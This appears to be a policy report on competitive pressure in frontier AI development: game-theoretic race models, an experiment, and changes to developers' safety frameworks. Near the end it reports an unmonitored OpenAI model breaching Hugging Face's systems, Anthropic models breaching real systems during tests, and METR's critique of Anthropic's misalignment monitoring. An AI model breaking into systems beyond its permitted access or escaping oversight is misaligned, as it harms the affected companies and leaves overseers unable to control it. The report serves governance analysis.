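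China's rules complicate the claim that review before release loses the race. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion. Under technical requirements from 2024, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The national internet regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but could not offer it to everyone until the end of August.

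Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier under this system, so compulsory review before release does not by itself make a country uncompetitive. But they might have come closer without it. The reviews look largely for forbidden political content, which is easier to test for than the ability to help make a biological weapon. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, so companies remain free to train models and use them internally. An American rule limited to release would leave developers the same freedom.

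### Incumbents, start-ups and open weights

Large companies absorb fixed costs more easily than start-ups, so suspicion is reasonable when Anthropic proposes a law that its future competitors would have to obey.

The usual way to spare small developers is to set a threshold. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with ten employees is far below that. But a threshold doesn't spare a well-funded challenger that crosses the spending line before it has much revenue, or companies that build on a covered model if a law extends to them, as City Journal said the original New York bill did.

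Unlike paperwork, waiting time falls hardest on the developer with the most capable model. A rule that delays only the strongest models gives other developers a chance to catch up. Meta and SpaceXAI, which were trying to do so, both released updated models in the week that GPT-5.6 came out. Anthropic's proposal also says that obeying the federal rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law, a provision that a company seeking protection for itself would be unlikely to propose. The charge that regulation protects incumbents is therefore stronger against licences and elaborate paperwork than against a short test for the leading models.

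Open-weight developers have more reason to complain. If evaluators find a fault in a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can often add a filter or restrict access. Users can remove these safeguards from a model whose weights they hold, so the same finding could mean that an open-weight developer is never allowed to publish the model. SB 1047 would have been especially hard on these developers because it required a way to shut a model down. CSIS finds that no newer bill in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains this requirement. Thresholds exempt small open-weight projects but not frontier models with published weights. If American developers stopped publishing those models, more users would probably turn to Chinese ones.

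### Rules that age and benefits that arrive late

Amodei himself gives good evidence for the objection that rules become outdated quickly. He writes that under Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, a fixed list of requirements is likely to use up 95% of the compliance effort on things that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy, but Congress takes years to change a law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology.

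One reply is that the statute could set the aims and let an agency update the tests, as in Anthropic's suggestion of a yearly review of which developers the law covers. Another is to rely on liability, at least for damage that a company could afford to pay for. Courts can decide cases without a list of tests from an earlier year, and the threat of a lawsuit adds no fixed wait before release.

Delay also postpones benefits for patients and small businesses, and giving cyber defenders early access does not help them. The wait is short compared with medicine, where Amodei estimates that getting through the regulators usually takes seven to eight years. But Congress expanded the Food and Drug Administration's powers step by step over the twentieth century, and a four-week test for AI could grow in the same way. A statutory deadline for each decision would help prevent that.

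Supporters of testing reply that greater trust could speed up adoption, but nobody has yet shown that a tested frontier model sells faster. Amodei's four tests may not build much of that trust, because a hospital that doubts whether a model reads scans correctly learns little from a test of whether the model can design a pathogen.

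## How does competition push developers to take risks, and when would a rival hold back?

A developer has the most reason to cut precautions when a rival is close behind and it would hate to see that rival win. The rival may hold back if it fears a disaster more than it values getting ahead, but usually only if it expects the leader to hold back too. These conclusions come mainly from game theory, with some support from one laboratory experiment. They show what each side of the American debate has to assume, but evidence about real companies is still needed.

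### How a small lead makes the leader careless

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The outcome depends on three quantities.

- **Capability** is a team's skill at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between zero and a maximum.
- **Safety level** runs from 0, no precautions, to 1, complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.
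- **Enmity** is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Only the winner's precautions matter. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between the teams.

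Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%.

At an enmity of 0.5, the leader stops at a safety level of 0.4 because, if it took more precautions, the follower would gain by undercutting it. To beat a leader at 0.4, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.2, and winning that way would be worth about 0.2 to it. Losing is worth the same, since the leader succeeds 40% of the time and the follower values that success at 0.5. So the possibility of being undercut is enough to make the leader cut corners, even if the follower never does.

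Both sides of the American debate can use this result. A bigger lead makes the leader safer, which is a reason to protect that lead. At an enmity of 1, shrinking the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. But a rule that made every team take full precautions would eliminate the danger, and the most capable team would still win.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams can be more dangerous when they know more. The table gives the chance of disaster their formulas imply when the maximum capability is 2, which means skill can affect a team's score twice as much as precautions can.

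| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change who wins, but it knows the cut would make its own victory more dangerous. Once it learns that a rival is just behind, it knows a small cut may decide the race. For some combinations of low enmity and low maximum capability, the second row is more dangerous than the third, but complete ignorance is never the most dangerous case.

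The model leaves out a lot. Its teams choose once and can't respond to each other, whereas real developers release several AI systems a year and watch their rivals closely. The model also assumes that only the winning team can cause a disaster, though a careless follower could cause one too.

### When two firms would slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow for such responses. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can occur only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, at a rate that may grow with the distance above it, and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at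 a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

If two firms start at the threshold and both race, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace, which here means moving at the same speed as the threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β) a year, but they face no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to annual growth. Joint pacing is at least as profitable as joint racing when the effective hazard is at least this high. The effective hazard is the constant disaster rate that would make a race worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual rate, which may rise over time.

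With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2 a year, joint pacing does at least as well as joint racing when the effective hazard is 0.1 a year or more. A hazard of 0.1 is roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year.

Even when both firms would do better by pacing, they will pace only if pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. In this model, pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same cutoff of 0.1, because each firm can threaten to race forever if the other speeds up. But racing also remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 a year if α is 0.5 and β is 0.3.

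| Effective hazard per year | What firms that start level on the threshold can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing, since racing regardless of the rival no longer pays |

In the middle range, a firm can't bring about joint pacing just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a leader that slows until its rival catches up, then has to race again because the rival never slowed. The leader earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profit, less than 2% below the 0.345 it would have earned by racing from the start. Two firms that started level and paced together would each earn 0.4, which is 16% more than from racing.

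When the risk of disaster is above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival is certain to race. The danger depends on the most advanced model, so a leader that slows at the threshold keeps everyone safe until the follower catches up. Restraint by one developer is therefore not always futile, though this case requires a very high risk of disaster and a follower that is still behind.

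The firms in this model care only about their own profits, which may not be enough to make them pace. Saeri and colleagues' survey gives a five-year estimate of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics that works out to about 3.6% a year, well below 10%, and many of those harms would not put an AI company out of business. Frontier companies' revenue has also grown much faster than the 20% a year in the example, which makes racing more attractive. A company that also cared about harm to the public would pace at a lower level of risk.

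Faster safety research helps because developers give up less growth by pacing themselves. If the threshold rose at a speed of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.1 to 0.04. But pacing has to begin in time. A leader already far above the threshold keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

### Why hidden progress undermines pacing

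Fudenberg and Koh also add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which a rival can't see the model. A firm that secretly races during this lag builds a lead before its rival can respond. With a six-month lag and g = 0.5, the lead equals three months of full-speed development.

In the middle range of risk, joint pacing therefore works only if the lag is short enough, and the longest workable lag depends heavily on the danger. Suppose the firms discount future profits at 25% a year and the disaster rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. With the other numbers from the example, the paper's formula puts the longest workable lag at about five months if the disaster rate is 0.11 a year, and at more than two years if it is 0.15. When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is.

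Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside each company to reveal progress sooner. A test just before release would come too late to do this. California requires summaries of risks from internal use, but these go to a state office, so they don't by themselves reassure a rival.

In the 2013 model, information about rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous because teams move only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its precautions. When firms move repeatedly, the same information lets them detect when a rival abandons mutual restraint and respond. Publishing capabilities without any prospect of such restraint could still make a race worse.

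*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, looks at firms that can't restart once they stop. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms can't observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition in which each holds out, hoping the other will stop first, so they can keep racing even though both would like to stop.

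### One company's restraint compared with a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three companies, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on more capable models.

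In Gan's illustrative scenario, the racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, and chooses other inputs so that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research.

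The companies race for two reasons. Each gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but counts only its own share of the danger. Each also competes for a commercial prize, which it is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%. In this model, adding companies makes the race more dangerous, so the "5 major American companies vigorously competing" whom David Sacks celebrated would be a source of risk.

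When one company adopts the slow pace by itself, its rivals slow down too, but not as much, so the assumption that they never respond is too strong here. Gan adds that rivals' reaction depends on how the prize is shared and may not reinforce the first company's restraint.

Safety research alone is a weak remedy in the model. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, but could still choose its own speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 would not slow the race either, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

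If every company published its findings on capabilities immediately, research would slow down, because none could get ahead and all would choose the pace they would set if they coordinated. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some results, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

The common rule is also far stricter than a 69-month period makes it sound. By Gan's formula, a company would have to cut the share of its computing power that it uses for capability research from 50% to less than 0.1% to make the period last that long. That is close to a halt, and much stricter than a supporter of pacing might have in mind. Halving the share to 25% would add only about four months, because computing power keeps doubling every six months in the model and even a small share soon amounts to a lot.

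### What people do in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies, and analysed results from 338 people. In each round, each participant chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money.

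A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. A winner who had played it in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of doing so, depending on the group, and one who had played it in half the rounds had half that chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before the experiment, and both failed. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% did not play Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%. A separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

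The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices made after the first round. The clearest result was that people copied their rivals. When participants were tied with their rival and had just played Safe, their odds of playing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the evidence that rivals copy each other's risks. When both participants had just played Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that left out first-round choices. Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to play Unsafe again.

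The experiment can't show that competition makes people take more risks than they would alone, because every participant had a rival. The setback also affected only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could ruin competitors and bystanders too. In the group with a 10% maximum risk, Unsafe was not a bad choice, since two participants who always played it could expect about 61 units each over nine rounds, compared with 59 for two who always played Safe.

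Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that when the risk was 90%, the only equilibrium was to start Safe and then copy the rival. At 60%, the equilibrium was for both players to play Unsafe throughout. Yet the groups facing these two risks behaved much alike, which suggests that people may keep racing even when the risk is high enough to make restraint the better strategy.

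A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), had frontier language models play the same race and extended it to more than two companies. The models' strategies were more extreme than people's, so simulated players are a doubtful guide to how human executives would behave.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people think of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. If they are right, mutual restraint will fail unless somebody enforces it.

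In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that it doesn't fit the contest between countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They start with the payoffs a supporter of racing would accept, then change them one at a time. The table gives one country's payoffs, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

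| Assumption | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A joint race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning brings less power | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A joint race raises several separate risks, including loss of control over AI and nuclear instability, and leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. Accounting for these harms lowers the value of a joint race for everyone, but the race is still a prisoner's dilemma.

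A country that races alone may gain less if it cannot dominate the others. Rivals could steal its models, learn from their outputs or sabotage its data centres. If this makes racing alone worth only as much as mutual restraint, the country does equally well either way when its rival holds back. It still does better by racing when its rival races, so racing is never the worse choice.

Only the last change makes it better for a country to hold back when its rival does. The result is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. A hunter who expects the others to leave does better to go after a hare alone. The two philosophers justify this change by what countries could achieve together, such as joint safety research and agreements with verification and enforcement. But countries have to negotiate those benefits, and one that merely slows down without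 an agreement doesn't get them. The final table therefore describes a successful agreement better than it describes informal restraint.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, uses probabilities to reach a similar conclusion in his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Suppose a country thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, since this lowers the risk and gives it a better world if humanity survives. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so the country may well prefer to hold back too, even without a treaty.

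The decisive assumption is whether each side would rather race alone or have both sides hold back. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if they would rather race alone, and a stag hunt if they prefer joint restraint. In Carlsmith's example, a country's preference depends on how much it minds sharing the future with its rival. If extinction is worth 0 and a world led by the country is worth 1, racing alone is worth 0.5, and joint restraint is better if a shared world is worth more than about 0.56. If a shared world is worth the average of a world led by the country and a world led by its rival, the country should prefer joint restraint unless it thinks the rival's world would be barely better than extinction.

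People who agree about the technical risks can still disagree about the race, because they differ on how bad a rival's victory would be, which the 2013 model calls enmity. An American who expects Chinese leadership in AI to mean permanent tyranny will see a prisoner's dilemma. The same person may see a stag hunt between Anthropic and Google, because a safe success by either would be tolerable. The probability of disaster also matters. If rushing carried only a 5% risk of extinction, few countries that wanted to win would hold back.

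A stag hunt does not guarantee restraint, because holding back alone is the worst outcome in every row of the table. A country that expects its rival to race should therefore race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, because they don't think such certainty is realistic. They also argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If so, American officials who insist that China will never slow down may help make it less likely to do so.

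A government that doesn't believe in the danger fits neither game. Carlsmith notes that it may rush regardless of what others do, and may not want a deal in which everyone slows down. Predicting what a rival will do therefore requires knowing what its leaders believe about the risks, which can't be learned from a payoff table drawn up in Washington.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They warn that by racing, the United States could provoke China to race too, with three dangers: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, and humanity might lose control of AI. Moonshot and Z.ai are clearly trying to catch up with American models, but this doesn't settle whether China is racing, because companies would do that for commercial reasons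 even if their government had no plan to dominate the world with AI.

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum supported the same view by noting that governments were investing little in frontier AI and that many frontier models had open weights. Chinese developers still publish their models' weights, but the point about investment is less persuasive now that the House committees have reported state funds and subsidised computing.

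### What one developer can do alone

Carlsmith uses the term "capability restraint" for limiting the development of more capable AI when safety requires it. He distinguishes between restraint that one actor can manage alone and restraint that several have to exercise together.

A leading developer can "burn a lead", which means using its lead time for safety work without falling behind. This is the easiest kind of restraint to reconcile with the race argument because the developer stays ahead, but it can last only as long as the lead. An American developer may have only weeks before another American company overtakes it, even if its closest Chinese rival is months behind. If the 2013 model is right, using up the lead also puts the developer under more pressure to cut its precautions.

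A developer may drop out of the race because it refuses to risk causing a catastrophe itself, even if someone else is likely to cause one. It may also hope to ease the pressure on others a little, or to act as it wishes everyone in its position would. It can still do safety research and share it. But the developers still racing keep creating the danger, and the most careful company no longer has a frontier model to study.

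Because of these limits, Carlsmith puts more weight on collective restraint. He is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, since solving this kind of coordination problem is a basic job of government. International restraint is harder because there is no world government to enforce it, and he isn't sure that anyone should want one. He worries that enforcement could concentrate power, and that a badly designed slowdown could give up ground to authoritarian states.

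He also accepts that delay means more deaths if safe superintelligence would cure diseases and reduce other dangers. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. He calculates that even if superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He expects safety research to reduce the risk by that much each year for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

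This calculation assumes that everyone slows down. If one developer pauses alone, the others keep building, so the world gives up less of the benefit but also gains less safety. The pause may still be worthwhile if it produces safety research that the others use, or if it persuades them to slow down too.

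## Have developers lowered their safety margins under competition?

In the clearest case, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It did so in February 2026 and gave competition as a main reason, but it kept the safeguards it already had. There is less evidence that competition has weakened safeguards in use. Some tests have become shorter and some safety reports have come late, but cost, error and better automation could explain much of that.

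### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other AI company had a policy of this kind. Anthropic promised to have a matching set of safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon. It called these sets AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, came to include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, along with stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. The company left the higher levels largely undefined and hoped to define them later.

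*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes Anthropic's description of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic would stop if the safeguards weren't ready in time. The 2023 version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

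The promise therefore depended on rivals' conduct for 16 months before Anthropic dropped it, although the company put this in a footnote.

### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model's weights is now among the industry recommendations. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It says these goals are "not hard commitments".

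Anthropic's justification applies the race argument to companies. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
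- **Its close rivals are all careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make the same argument. It will match or exceed their protections and delay until it can.
- **A rival has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

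In version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

The appendix contains no commitment for the case that matters most in the race argument, a careless rival close behind. It also contains none for the case in which Anthropic can't tell how careful a rival is, and the company admits that it will often lack this information. Under the 2024 exception, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if it had a careless rival. Now it has to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or that it is well ahead of them. The new policy therefore doesn't require the pause that the old one did when Anthropic knows nothing about its rivals.

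The first commitment is a promise to "burn a lead", in Carlsmith's phrase. It will seldom apply while the leading American developers are only weeks apart.

Anthropic added a check on its own use of the race argument. If it concludes that the industry is creating a high risk but goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose the danger anyway, it must report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

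Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months, as the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Anthropic may pause in situations the appendix does not cover |
| 3.2 (29 April) | The Trust can demand outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 (26 May) | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
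| 3.4 (8 July) | New definition of the threshold for automated research; at least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, see the full Risk Report |

In Version 3.1, Anthropic partly answers critics of the dropped pledge by saying it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even if it had no lead and none of its rivals were careful. This is a statement of intent, and nobody could show that the company had broken it.

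The July change could matter more. Anthropic decided that its models would not cross the threshold for automated research if they dramatically sped up the work but the overall pace of progress stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed. It argues that such a trend would probably continue without accelerating, and that the threshold is meant to capture runaway self-improvement. The reasoning is sensible, but AI could now do far more of the company's research before the strictest rules apply.

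### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

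Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the evidence had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement. The research organisation RAND describes the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

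Competition is still essential to the argument. A developer with no rivals could wait until it was able to meet a security standard it can't yet meet, and would lose only time and revenue. Anthropic says it can't wait because others won't. But a company that only wanted the revenue could give the same reason, and an outsider can't tell from the policy which motive a company has.

Critics say Anthropic broke its word. Some say employees had described the policy as binding and people had relied on it in deciding where to work. Williams and Freund make a milder charge. They note that the exception made the promise conditional in principle, but find that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. They also think the company is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have drawn attention to the danger in a way that a Risk Report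 won't if the company uses it to admit high risk and then justify deployment.

They nevertheless came to see the update more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger enormous costs.

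The defence is fairly good on the narrow question, because Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy and had published an exception. But the company withdrew its promise before the promise had ever required a pause, so rivals deciding whether to match its restraint will reasonably give less weight to its next voluntary commitment.

Williams and Freund point out that, by its own logic, Anthropic ought to campaign hard for rules that bind everyone. It has since done more of this, and in June 2026 it proposed tests that could block a release. Its private drafting has been less impressive. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked Anthropic bill not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

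### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind count their rivals' conduct

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explicitly allows the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

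OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The passage describing this practice doesn't require an announcement.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) treats rivals' models as one consideration among several. It states that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google DeepMind may also consider its security adequate if it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models.

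| Developer | What it looks for in rivals | What follows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong safeguards, or no rival close behind | It must delay until its own safeguards are good enough | No commitment if a close rival is careless or unknown |
| OpenAI | Release of a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its requirements in that area | It must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
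| Google DeepMind | Similar public models with few safeguards | It may count its own release as adding little risk | It must still judge the remaining risk acceptable |

The reasoning behind these clauses holds for some dangers. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, another company's refusal to explain it protects few people. But it fails when each new model adds a danger of its own. A model that escapes its developer's control causes an additional accident, even if a more careless developer has already lost control of another. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this, since for models that could automate AI research it does not list rivals' safeguards among the considerations for deployment, although it still takes their security into account.

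OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival limits how far its standards can fall. Two companies that followed it could not keep undercutting each other, though both could lower their standards to just above those of the least careful developer. In the Google DeepMind passage, the only minimum is the company's own view of acceptable risk.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared in April 2025, but permission to lower a safeguard isn't evidence that anyone has lowered one. In August 2026, after one of its models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI raised its safeguards and did not invoke the clause. Google DeepMind also tightened its rules, in the same version that contains the passage on marginal risk. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company raised its security standard to cover insiders and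 well-resourced criminals, though it still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

### Shorter tests, late reports and missing monitors

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had since significantly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI maintained that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

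Outside testers' time with models has not fallen steadily since. In miclchen's list, METR had longer with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5, but Britain's AI Security Institute had less time with Claude Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor. Automation explains some of the shortening, because a good automated test can replace weeks of manual work. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and reserves slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, for cases that need more evidence.

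Some evidence still takes months to collect. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk and found that stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Releasing models faster than their risks can be studied is probably the most important way speed reduces the safety margin, and it can happen without any company relaxing a rule. Developers would release models quickly even without rivals, because customers pay for better ones, but competition makes it expensive to wait for the results.

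Several safety reports came late or not at all in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later. Competition may have led these companies to launch before the reports were ready, but finishing a report takes only a few days, so it is at least as good an explanation that the companies gave the reports low priority. California's SB 53 has since made such reports mandatory.

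Companies have also narrowed the list of dangers their policies cover. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped requiring tests for mass persuasion under its framework. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it handles the problem through its usage rules. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic removed references to cyber operations without giving a reason. Cyber operations had been under assessment but were never a formal category. Less than two months later, although its policy did not require it, Anthropic kept Mythos from general release because of the model's hacking ability.

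In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

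A company in a race has an obvious reason to avoid such a cost, but OpenAI said it had misjudged where the danger lay. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. The two rivals may have had the same gap because both were saving money, or because neither understood what its models could do. OpenAI's response is easier to interpret, because it accepted the extra cost and some delay to its research, which it probably would not have done if competition always decided the matter.

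OpenAI's written framework still fell behind its models. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level, at which a model creates a new kind of severe danger. On 7 August it concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and by 18 August it had not finished rewriting the framework.

A reported staffing change deserves less weight. The Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

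### What METR found at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report in which it judged the danger of catastrophe from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer did not intend, to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this judgment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training.

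They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples the company withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

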